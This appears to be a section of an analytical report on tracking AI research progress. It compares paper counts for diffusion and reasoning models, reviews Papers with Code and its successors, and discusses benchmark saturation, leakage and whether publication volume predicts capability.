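In Khanbayov and Kurban's counts, diffusion models pass 1 percent of papers in 2022, 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. The lag is therefore two, three or four years from the 2020 paper, or seven, eight or nine years from 2015, so the choice of starting date affects it more than the choice of threshold. The growth date is probably also 2022, because the share doubled that year if there were fewer than 58 diffusion papers in 2021. That seems likely, since the topic had been almost absent from the conferences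 until then.

At a threshold of 1 percent, research interest in diffusion models came before public fame. The 128 papers from 2022 had deadlines no later than May, so they were finished before Stable Diffusion came out and mostly before DALL·E 2. However, the year's count was only complete after NeurIPS met, around the start of December. By then the State of AI Report for 2022, which survives as the lecture slides *LEKTsIYa 8 State of the art AI*, had already stated that diffusion models "took the computer vision world by storm". The conference totals therefore lagged behind press coverage. At a threshold of 5 percent, even the papers came after the image generators.

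A preprint count could have given a useful warning, perhaps in late 2021 or early 2022, but the available figures are too narrow to confirm this. *Diffusion-Based Visual Art Creation* (2024) reports that diffusion methods rose from around 20 percent of its selected papers in 2020 to over 70 percent in 2023, but it is a survey of diffusion-based art, so its sample is bound to contain many such papers. *Diffusion Models in NLP* (2023) found that the first three papers applying diffusion to language appeared in 2021, followed by another 19 in 2022. These numbers are small, but they suggest the method reached language research about a year after the 2020 paper.

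The share of diffusion papers at the conferences fell slightly in 2025, although their number rose by 24 percent. The trend on arXiv may be different. *The Pulse of AI Research*, a set of slides on a personal website, groups 105,983 papers from cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.CL and stat.ML into 20 topics. The share of papers in its diffusion topic grew from 3.8 to 4.8 percent between January 2025 and March 2026. The four arXiv categories leave out computer vision, so diffusion may have been levelling off in vision while it spread elsewhere.

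### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. During training, it attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions, and receives a reward when its final answer is right.

One widely used training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer i gets a score relative to the group:

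Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is the reward. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The procedure then makes the steps in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, as a preview in September 2024, without a full method paper. Researchers could see that long reasoning worked but had to guess how OpenAI had trained the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, along with a paper. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to spend more time on a problem by reconsidering its first approach.

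The R1 paper gave other groups much to build on. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the team trained R1-Zero without supervised examples. They avoided using a neural network to judge the answers because the model might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. R1-Zero's output was hard to read, so the team added example solutions and further training stages to make R1. They also reported two approaches that had failed, and used 800,000 samples from R1 to train smaller models. By May 2025, other researchers had made enough attempts to reproduce the work for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

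At the five conferences, "reasoning" rose from 0.3 percent of papers in 2024 to 1.1 percent in 2025, which passes the 1 percent level and meets the doubling rule. The 2024 papers were due no later than May 2024, before o1 was released. The 2025 deadlines all came after the release, with ICLR's within weeks, CVPR's about two months later, and the other three at least four months later. The timing of the jump is therefore what one would expect if o1 and R1 caused it.

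The label is weak, though, because "reasoning" is an old and general word in AI. Researchers had been prompting language models to reason step by step since early 2022, yet Khanbayov and Kurban list no uses of the keyword in 2023, which is hard to believe of 12,121 AI papers. Perhaps their source of keywords changed between the years, which could also explain some of the growth from 47 to 216.

*The Pulse of AI Research* tracks a topic defined by the words "reasoning", "cot" (chain of thought) and "thought". The topic grew from 2.2 to 4.3 percent, a factor of 1.95, so a rule that requires doubling would narrowly miss it. The series begins in January 2025, four months after o1, when the topic was already above 1 percent, so it shows growth after R1 but not when the growth began.

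*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed timing. Its system has followed Hugging Face Daily Papers, a list of arXiv papers that users vote on, since May 2023. A language model gives each paper a few topic labels, and the system merges similar labels every month. By April 2026 it had processed 13,388 papers.

Large language models and diffusion models led the list in early 2025, but reinforcement learning had overtaken both by the middle of the year. Methods within reinforcement learning changed even faster. In mid-2024, about a quarter of the reinforcement learning papers mentioned training on human preferences, the usual approach for chatbots. By early 2025, about 65 percent mentioned GRPO, the method used to train R1. This suggests a lag of a few months at most between R1's release and its effect on research papers.

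But the list contains only 2 to 3 percent of arXiv's papers, chosen because people found them interesting, so it should pick up a fashion sooner than arXiv as a whole and exaggerate its size. Reinforcement learning probably excited people the most, but the other sources show more papers on other topics. At the 2025 conferences, the label "reinforcement learning" had about 595 papers, fewer than half as many as "large language models". In *The Pulse of AI Research*, the reinforcement-learning topic reached 6.2 percent by March 2026, behind agents at 7.9 percent and language models at 7.2 percent.

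Du and colleagues also calculate that the median topic takes eight months to reach its highest share and then loses half of it within a month. The eight-month figure is a plausible guide to how fast topics on this list rise, but the one-month figure is probably mostly noise, because the calculation includes topics with as few as 15 papers. A topic with a steady average of two papers a month will by chance have four or five in its best month and usually return to about two in the next, which looks like a collapse even though the average hasn't changed.

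Surveys exaggerate growth in a different way, by favouring recent work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) includes 8 papers from 2024 and 109 from 2025, and calls this an explosive surge. A survey written two years earlier might have found a surge in 2023. The other evidence also shows growth, but the factor of 14 is a poor measure of its size.

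Paper counts rose for reasoning models only after the models were widely known. o1 was a product from the best-known AI company, and people interested in AI had heard of it before the follow-up papers existed. People also began using DeepSeek's models before most of the research on them came out. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model-access service OpenRouter, found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together made up over half of all use of open models early in the study period, which began in late 2024. An analyst who waited for the full 2025 conference count to pass 1 percent would have waited until December 2025, 15 months after o1 was released.

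### Preprint dates and conference dates

Preprints shorten the wait considerably. The main papers behind the three methods all appeared on arXiv months before their formal publication.

| Paper | On arXiv | Conference or journal | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First diffusion paper | March 2015 | ICML, July 2015 | 4 months |
| Transformer | June 2017 | NeurIPS, December 2017 | 6 months |
| BERT | October 2018 | NAACL, June 2019 | 8 months |
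| Improved diffusion model | June 2020 | NeurIPS, December 2020 | 6 months |
| Vision transformer | October 2020 | ICLR, May 2021 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | *Nature*, September 2025 | 8 months |

A new topic therefore appears in monthly preprint counts about half a year before it appears in conference programmes, and earlier still relative to yearly conference totals. arXiv's delay before announcing a paper is trivial by comparison. The lead is shorter when researchers wait for acceptance before posting, as many language researchers used to do.

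Preprints and conference papers can also give different dates because they cover different research. Kostikova and colleagues found that by late 2024 over 75 percent of ACL papers were about language models, against just over 30 percent of papers in the four arXiv categories they studied. The arXiv share had not yet reached 50 percent, a threshold ACL had passed long before. Six months of publication delay can't account for a difference that large. The arXiv set includes computer vision and general machine learning, where language models arrived later.

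Nobody seems to have published a monthly count for any of the three methods that covers all of arXiv's AI categories from the method's start. The transformer series covers only cs.CL, the diffusion data come from conference counts and small surveys, and the broad arXiv series on reasoning starts after o1. The conclusion that the conference count of diffusion papers lagged behind the news may therefore not hold for preprints.

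A script could fill the gap for diffusion models by using arXiv's search API to count the papers with "diffusion model" in the abstract in each month since March 2015, along with all papers in the same categories. That would take about 280 requests, or 14 minutes at the permitted speed. The search should include "score-based", because some early papers used that name for closely related models, and leaving them out would make the lag look longer. For reasoning models, the series should begin no later than 2021, before step-by-step prompting became popular. It should count "chain of thought" separately from "GRPO" and "verifiable rewards", to avoid mixing papers that only prompt a model to reason with papers that train one to do it.

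## Following results task by task: Papers with Code and its successors

Paper counts can show when researchers took up diffusion models, but not how good the images were. Judging that requires the scores that papers report on benchmarks, which are standard tests made up of a dataset and a way to score systems on it. The website Papers with Code collected these scores from 2018 to 2025, and some of the largest studies of AI benchmarks use its data.

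### What the site recorded

Each result on Papers with Code consisted of a task, a dataset, a metric and a score. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) gives three examples, all for image classification, from a 2019 paper on EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks.

| Model | Dataset | Metric | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy | 0.844 |
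| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy | 0.971 |
| EfficientNet | Stanford Cars | Accuracy | 0.947 |

Top-1 accuracy is the fraction of images for which the model's first guess is right. Top-5 accuracy is the fraction for which any of its first five guesses is right. Each combination of task, dataset and metric has its own leaderboard, so this paper adds a row to three leaderboards. A paper with no comparable score adds no rows. A task's best score may therefore stay the same after a hundred papers or rise by ten points after one.

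The site also linked papers to their code and labelled them with the methods they used. Each method had a page with a chart of its use over time. These charts counted papers, so they had the usual problems of paper counts and did not show whether a method worked well. *CoCon* (2023), a dataset about how papers use earlier research outputs, drew on the site for its datasets, methods, models and tasks.

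*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes how entries got into the database. Anyone could add a task or a result, as long as the result had appeared on a preprint server, in conference proceedings or in a journal. Once someone added a task or dataset, the site searched arXiv by keyword for other papers that used it. A paper that named a dataset several times could count as using it, even if its authors had only discussed it.

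### From a table in a paper to a leaderboard

Copying scores by hand is slow, and people make mistakes. The team behind the site therefore built AxCell, a program that finds results in a paper's LaTeX source (the text files from which authors typeset a paper). About 90 percent of the machine-learning papers they collected from arXiv had such files. For the EfficientNet paper, the program would work roughly as follows:

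1. It extracts the text and tables. A classifier reads the captions and discards irrelevant tables, such as lists of training settings.
2. A second classifier labels each remaining cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, somebody else's model or something else. To work out what "EfficientNet-B7" is, it looks at sentences in the paper that contain the name.
3. For a number such as 84.4%, the program collects clues from the same row and column, the caption, the abstract and the rest of the text. "ImageNet" in the caption and "top-1" above the column would be good clues.
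4. It uses the clues to pick the most probable leaderboard from a fixed list.
5. It converts 84.4% to 0.844, drops the scores of other people's models and keeps the paper's best score for each leaderboard.

To choose a leaderboard k from clues e₁ to eₘ, the program uses Bayes' rule and treats the clues as independent:

P(k | e₁, …, eₘ) ∝ P(k) × P(e₁ | k) × … × P(eₘ | k)

A word carries more weight when it could refer to fewer metrics. A word that fits 50 metrics gives each a weight of 1/50, while a word that fits two gives each 1/2. The program also allows for words that appear by accident, which happens more often in the full text than in a table.

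AxCell was much better than its predecessor but still made many errors. In the main test, 37 percent of the records it extracted were completely right, and it found 23 percent of the records it should have. Many of the errors involved the scores. In a smaller test on language papers, 66 percent of its combinations of task, dataset and metric were right, but only 27 percent were right when the score also had to match.

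The site therefore left the final choice to a person, who selected a number in a paper and then picked one of five leaderboards suggested by the program. In a test on tables that people had already labelled, the five suggestions included the right leaderboard for 85 percent of speech-recognition results and 97 percent of results on semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image). The suggestions were probably less accurate for other subjects, because the team had tuned its word lists by hand for these two.

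After a person approved the EfficientNet record, it appeared on the ImageNet leaderboard. If its score of 0.844 beat every earlier score, it became the state of the art, and the line on the leaderboard's chart rose at the paper's date.

### The site's history and closure

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, started a similar collection in 2017 as a measurement project, gathering AI problems, datasets and published scores in a public notebook. Papers with Code followed in 2018, and Facebook (now Meta) later bought it. Robert Stojnic, who helped create the site and co-wrote the AxCell paper, was publishing as a Facebook researcher by April 2020.

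Meta closed the site in July 2025, taking the leaderboards offline along with the API that let programs query them. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* dates the closure to 24 to 25 July, the dates it says users cite. CodeSOTA is not a neutral source because it runs a competing site, but users elsewhere noticed the change at about the same time.

The Papers with Code data survive in an archive whose licence permits reuse. Papers With Code 2, a community site built on the archive, lists 40,176 benchmarks across 2,101 tasks. Coursera gives much smaller figures for the original site: 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. It credits them to a blog post by Stojnic. These figures must date from the site's early years, since Koch and colleagues found 60,647 papers linked to datasets in June 2021.

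Even this large archive has no scores for some subjects. It lists 2,366 papers on uncertainty quantification, the study of how sure a model should be of its answers, but no benchmarks. An analyst can count papers on that subject but can't use the archive to follow results.

Every leaderboard in the archive also stops at the closure in mid-2025. A chart that runs into 2026 will show progress halting on every task at once because the data ends there, not because research slowed.

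### The successors

No single site has replaced everything that Papers with Code did. Its old address now leads to Trending Papers, a page on Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open AI models and datasets. Coursera describes the page as a curated feed of popular papers with links to their code. It does not replace the old leaderboards.

Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, launched a revival of Papers with Code under the old name in mid-May 2026. A week later, he reported about 3,000 results in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026). Leaderboards on the site can have several metrics. The one for speech recognition, for example, shows both error rate and speed. The site also accepts blog posts and other documents not on arXiv.

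On the forum Hacker News, Niels Rogge explained that AI agents read the papers and generate the leaderboards, and that Rogge was so far the only person checking the results. The site had covered only high-impact papers already known to be state of the art. That is a sensible way to start a list of current leaders, but it makes a poor history because it doesn't show how typical results have changed or how many attempts failed to beat the record.

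CodeSOTA's *Trending papers, with their scores* lists 50 recent papers and leaves out any without at least one reproduced benchmark result. If the reproductions are sound, these scores deserve more trust than scores authors report for their own papers. But CodeSOTA is the only source for the reproductions, and 50 papers is a tiny number compared with the more than 10,000 computer-science papers arXiv receives each month. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026) advertises the site as the "calmer, stricter successor".

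OpenCodePapers and Papers With Code 2 are community attempts to keep the old kind of leaderboard going. Preserving the history is fairly easy, but adding new results takes either many volunteers or an extraction program that makes far fewer errors than AxCell did.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format for test results, with a shared collection that anyone can add to. Each record can include who ran the test, how they accessed the model and which settings they used. By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

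Many of these records are incomplete. The results came in 31 formats, and on average only 23 percent of the records in a format include the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and only 3 percent include the model's size. The collection covers text-based tests best and only partially supports tests with images or human judges. It records model runs without the old site's labels for methods, so it can show that a score rose but often not which technique raised it. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most often tested systems, so the collection is better for following commercial models than research ideas.

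### Who sets records, and on which datasets

Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, used Papers with Code to study who sets new benchmark records. Using about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks, they grouped researchers and institutions into communities based on more than co-authorship. Communities that persevered, involved several institutions or mixed kinds of organization, such as universities and companies, were more likely to set a new record.

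Perseverance may help partly because entering more often gives a group more chances to succeed. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also chose the benchmarks for their popularity, and they warn against extending the results to other benchmarks.

Koch and colleagues studied how papers on each task used datasets. They downloaded the whole Papers with Code site in June 2021 and selected 133 broad tasks, covering 26,691 papers that used 2,063 datasets. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient of dataset use, which is higher when papers rely on fewer datasets. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. Using a regression that adjusted for each task's size and age, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015, though the trend was weaker in language processing.

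Researchers were still making new datasets. In the median task, 62.5 percent of the datasets had been created for that task, but papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks 57.8 percent of the time. Borrowing was most extreme in image generation, where only 7.5 percent of papers evaluated their systems on datasets made for that task. Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all usage.

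The loose keyword search may exaggerate this concentration, because authors often mention famous datasets without using them. Koch and colleagues removed cases where the paper and the dataset had no task in common, but a paper on image classification that only discusses ImageNet would still count as using it. The site also had few papers from before 2015, so the trend covers just six years.

Because of this concentration, a few famous leaderboards contain most of the evidence, and the rest may have too few results to show a trend.

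### How scores move over time

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues tried to describe all the vision and language benchmarks on Papers with Code. They found 3,765 benchmarks covering 947 tasks, but only 51 percent had results from at least three different dates.

They then sorted the best-score curves by shape, using only those with at least five entries over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, about a sixth of the total.

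| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

A flat curve can mean that systems have reached the highest possible score, that researchers are stuck, or that they have lost interest. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases, but the number of papers still reporting results on the benchmark would help. A flat curve with 50 new entries a year is much better evidence of an obstacle than a flat curve with none.

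Ott and colleagues also wanted to compare gains across metrics with different scales. They divided each improvement by the total improvement on that benchmark:

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

Here Rᵢ is the new best score, Rᵢ₋₁ is the previous one, A is the first score and M is the latest best score. If the best score goes from 60 to 70, 78 and then 80, the three steps account for 50, 40 and 10 percent of the total gain. A benchmark that goes from 80 to 81, 81.8 and 82 gives the same values, although its score rose by only 2 points instead of 20. The measure shows when most of the progress on a benchmark happened, but not how large that progress was. Each new record also changes M, and therefore all the earlier values.

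Ott and colleagues found few regular patterns on these measures and concluded that progress on individual tasks was rather unpredictable. Large gains in language tasks clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, when BERT and similar models spread.

### Missing results

Some of the sudden rises may come from gaps in the data. To estimate how much was missing, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a random sample of 365 citing papers and found 14 with a new best score. That suggests about 291 such papers in total, but Papers with Code had only 95, or about a third.

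The estimate is rough because it depends on just 14 papers. Allowing for chance, the true share could be anywhere from about 20 to 54 percent. Even at 54 percent, the site would have missed almost half of the record-setting papers.

Missing results can change the shape of a curve, as in this invented example.

| Year | Actual best score | Leaderboard without the 2020 and 2021 papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
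| 2019 | 70 | 70 |
| 2020 | 75 | 70 |
| 2021 | 80 | 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 85 |

The actual scores rise steadily, but the leaderboard shows two years without progress and then a breakthrough. An analyst who finds such a jump should check the comparison table in the 2022 paper, which usually includes the best earlier results. AxCell dropped those rows by design because they reported results for other people's models.

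The data also contained simple errors. Ott and colleagues had to correct 87 metrics for which some leaderboards treated higher values as better and others treated lower values as better, an inconsistency that can make the worst system appear to be the state of the art.

### Self-reported scores and unequal tests

Authors mostly test their own systems, and they also choose and run the systems they compare them with. Kardas and colleagues cite ten language modelling papers from the ICLR 2018 conference that reported perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The best comparison systems in these papers differed by more than 50 points. An author who compares a new method with a weak system can report a large gain without coming near the state of the art.

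This problem would appear in the data as a gap between the scores that developers report and the scores that outsiders get for the same model and benchmark. The old leaderboards can't show this gap directly because the four-part record, unlike the Every Eval Ever format, had no field for who ran the test.

Scores can also differ even when everyone reports them honestly. Outside developers and authors have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Batzner and colleagues attribute the difference to different testing software. The gap of about 15 points is larger than many of the advances that leaderboards record.

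Results reported under the same metric name can differ in how they were calculated. Perplexity is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error on a text and N is the text's length. Some programs measure length in words and others in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. For Llama-2-7B, the same L gives a perplexity of 8.79 per word and 5.47 per token. On a leaderboard that mixes the two, switching programs could lower the model's score by more than a third, which would look like an improvement.

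Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared individual answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the order of the data had changed, so the two runs used different questions. On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and scored slightly above zero.

When a model is tested under different conditions, it usually ends up with several scores on the same benchmark. A leaderboard that keeps only the highest score hides these differences, and the best score drifts upwards. It is safer to keep all the scores and compare models only on results from the same software and settings, but this is difficult because most records omit the settings.

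### Saturated and leaked tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so similarly, near the highest possible score, that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks using the top five models on each. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, with the expected statistical error:

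index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

They counted a benchmark as highly saturated if its index was at least 0.7. On this definition, 29 of the 60 were.

That count depends heavily on the formula for SE, the standard error. The usual formula uses n, the number of test questions, but Akhtar and colleagues replaced n with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the first and fifth models score 91 and 89 percent. The usual standard error is 0.4 points, so the models clearly differ and the index is practically zero. With the square root, the standard error is 4.2 points and the index is 0.80, which counts as highly saturated.

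When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same saturation band, of which there are five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated. The index also doesn't require scores to be near the maximum, so a benchmark on which five models all score about 20 percent would count as saturated.

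Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This is partly a result of the formula, since more questions reduce the standard error and therefore the index. Benchmarks over five years old were more often in the saturated group than those under two (54.5 versus 42.9 percent), but this simple trend was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no benefit from keeping the test questions private, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

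Keeping test questions secret matters because a model trained on them can memorize the answers and score higher without any new ability. The best sign of a leak is a model that does much better on the published questions than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. A leaderboard for a single dataset can't show this gap, so an analyst has to look for a second version of the test.

Faulty questions can instead make scores too low. Akhtar and colleagues describe OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Some of its automatic checks reject working code, so scores can level off below 100 percent even though the models could do better. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly depended on whether models had seen the relevant code in training, so scores can understate ability on some problems and overstate it on others.

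### Results that never appear in a paper

Papers with Code required a result to appear in a preprint, conference paper or journal article. That rule suited a field in which the best systems came with papers, but Baack and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blog posts now largely define the state of the art. They found that 11 major developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks across 139 model releases in 2025.

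Companies choose which of these scores to publish, so a developer whose new model does poorly on one benchmark can highlight another. The first benchmark's leaderboard then has no entry for that model, and a reader can't tell whether it scored badly or nobody tested it. Baack and colleagues' collection could help readers find benchmarks that a developer highlighted for one model and dropped for the next, which are worth checking.

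On a leaderboard that accepts only results from papers, the best score may stay flat while company models score much higher. New papers on the task will keep appearing, so anyone who compares the scores with paper counts could mistake missing company results for a lack of progress. Rogge's site and Every Eval Ever partly fix this by accepting results published outside papers, but neither can include a score that a company decides not to publish.

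## Testing whether paper counts follow capability or attention

Papers on language models have multiplied since 2022, and the models have become far more capable. Any two series that keep rising will correlate, so a chart of both trends is weak evidence that one drives the other. For example, if a university publishes more AI papers every year and a shop sells more electric bicycles every year, the two counts will correlate even if neither affects the other.

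| Year | AI papers | Growth | Bicycles sold | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | | 50 | |
| 2 | 120 | 20% | 65 | 30% |
| 3 | 150 | 25% | 78 | 20% |
| 4 | 180 | 20% | 101 | 29% |
| 5 | 225 | 25% | 122 | 21% |
| 6 | 270 | 20% | 158 | 30% |

The correlation between paper counts and bicycle sales is 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between their growth rates is about −1, because bicycle sales grew fastest in the years when paper counts grew slowest. Comparing growth rates is better because it removes the shared upward trend.

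Choosing a lag after seeing the data can also mislead. Pairing each year's growth in papers with the following year's growth in sales raises the correlation to almost +1, so the university's papers seem to predict bicycle sales a year ahead. With so few growth rates, someone who tries several lags will nearly always find one that fits. It is safer to choose the lag beforehand and test it on later data.

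In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight kinds of curve to capability scores. It fitted each curve to the early scores only, measured the curve's error in predicting the next six months, then added one more score and repeated the procedure. The same method could test whether paper counts help predict capability. One forecast would use only the past trend in capability, and another would also use the growth in papers a year earlier. Paper counts have predictive value only if the second forecast has smaller errors. Even then, paper counts and capability might both depend on something else, most obviously money, which pays for researchers and computers.

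### The case for volume

More papers usually mean more research, and some of that research produces methods that make systems better. A successful method then attracts more researchers, who improve it further. If one paper in a thousand contains a method that leading developers adopt, doubling the number of papers from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the number of adopted methods from ten to twenty.

What happened after DeepSeek-R1 fits this account well. The attention it drew led many other groups to take up its training method within months, and the method worked.

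The argument is weakest in assuming a fixed rate of one in a thousand, because newcomers may pick easier problems than the people who were there first, or repeat each other's work. The argument also implies that paper counts rise after a success as well as before one, so a surge could signal future progress or be a response to progress that everybody has already seen.

### What research-productivity studies found

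Economists have tested whether more research brings proportionally more progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues used this relation:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, which gives a rough number of researchers. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace stayed roughly constant for decades, but by the 2010s sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

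The same arithmetic applies to paper counts. Suppose a capability index rises by 10 points every year while the number of papers doubles every two years.

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Gain on the index | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gain per 1,000 papers | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

Progress per paper has fallen by three quarters in four years, possibly because improvements have become harder to find. Alternatively, each paper may contain less research, or more papers may be about using AI rather than improving it. The gains may also have come from bigger computers all along, with little contribution from the papers. Bloom and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by measuring spending, which doesn't rise just because the same research is split into more papers.

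Falling productivity is compatible with steady progress as long as effort keeps growing. A different measure makes this clearer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate the returns to AI research:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less computing to train an equally good model. If it triples every year while research effort doubles every two years, r stays at about 3.2. By the measure that Bloom and colleagues use, productivity in the same field over the same period halves every two years.

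Paper counts are a poor denominator for that fraction. If AI writing tools made papers double every year while real effort grew as before, r would appear to be 1.6. This error matters because, in the models Davidson discusses, r determines whether AI systems that did their own research would set off ever faster progress or run into diminishing returns.

In *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, Besiroglu (2020) fitted a growth model of this kind to the machine learning fields of computer vision, language processing, and learning on graphs (networks of linked items). The study measured progress by benchmark results and found that research productivity was declining.

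One objection is that the result depends on how benchmark progress is measured. Suppose the best accuracy on a test rises from 40 to 80 percent in one period and from 80 to 90 percent in the next, with equal effort in both. The gain falls from 40 percentage points to 10, but the error rate falls by a factor of three and then by a factor of two, which is a much milder slowdown. The problem is worse on saturated tests, where a large improvement in a system can barely change its score.

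In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to test whether large fields keep taking up new ideas. They found that when a field publishes more papers a year, a larger share of its citations goes to papers that are already well known. In electrical engineering, the most cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 11.9 percent when it published about 50,000. Chu and Evans argue that readers faced with too many papers rely on the well-known ones, so new ideas are less likely to be noticed.

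If that holds for AI, a doubling of papers could even slow progress. However, the study measured turnover among famous papers, and a field can improve without such turnover. Researchers still cite the 2017 transformer paper because most language models still use transformers, and those models have improved enormously since. The transformer also took over language research within about three years while the field was growing fast, so crowding did not stop a good enough idea from spreading.

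### Comparing topics

Growth in funding and computing raises paper counts in most topics at once, so comparing topics is more informative than comparing a single pair of totals. If paper counts track contributions to capability, the topics with the most papers should have contributed the most to leading systems.

This prediction fails in the conference counts from Khanbayov and Kurban. Of the 2024 papers they counted, all submitted before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, 1,696 were on diffusion models and 47 had the keyword "reasoning", a ratio of 36 to 1. The keyword surely missed many relevant papers, but even if it missed nine out of ten, diffusion would still lead by more than three to one. Over the following year, reasoning mattered far more than diffusion for the leading language models. As far as anyone outside the labs knows, diffusion contributed little to them, although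 it transformed image generation. The ranking of topics by importance therefore depends on which systems count as leading.

Reinforcement learning, the technique behind reasoning models, is a more complicated case. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At the five conferences, the number of papers on reinforcement learning grew almost ninefold between 2017 and 2025, which would suggest a boom, but their share of all papers hardly changed.

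A useful paper can also take many years to have an effect. GRPO, the training method used for R1, is a variant of a technique that OpenAI researchers posted in 2017, when most reinforcement learning work was on games and robots. A test with a lag of one or two years would miss the effect of those papers.

Data preparation is probably the best example of a topic that contributes more than its fame suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public model-building recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, data account for about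 two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale.

These experiments used far less computing power than a commercial model, which may have put the recipes at a disadvantage. Davidson points out that many methods help more at larger scale, and gives a hypothetical example of one that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small training run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. The balance at the leading labs could therefore be more even.

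A count of data papers would need to exclude new datasets for testing models, because Patel and Han's finding concerns training text. The search would need phrases such as "pretraining data", "data filtering" and "deduplication", and someone would also need to read a sample of abstracts. Similar searches for architectures and optimizers would then allow a comparison of each topic's paper count with its share of the gain.

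### Papers that apply machine learning

Many papers in these counts only use AI systems and could not have improved them. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) collected 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 whose title or abstract mentions at least one of 255 machine-learning techniques. Computer science produced 28 percent of them, engineering 23 percent and medicine 15 percent.

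Those shares exaggerate how far machine learning has spread, because the list of techniques includes linear and logistic regression. A hospital study that uses logistic regression to find risk factors for a disease would count, though few people would call it AI research. A paper's field isn't enough to identify AI research either, since computer scientists also apply existing methods.

Sorting the papers by what each one does works better. Méndez Isla and colleagues cite a scheme by Ding and colleagues that sorts papers into theoretical advances in AI, modifications of existing models, uses of AI as a tool, and critical discussion. Papers that used AI as a tool were the most common in every broad area of science.

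A category's paper count can grow much faster than the work in it that could improve AI systems. Suppose a category has 1,000 papers, including 200 that advance machine learning, and two years later it has 2,000, including 220 that do. The total has doubled, but the number of papers that advance machine learning has grown by 10 percent.

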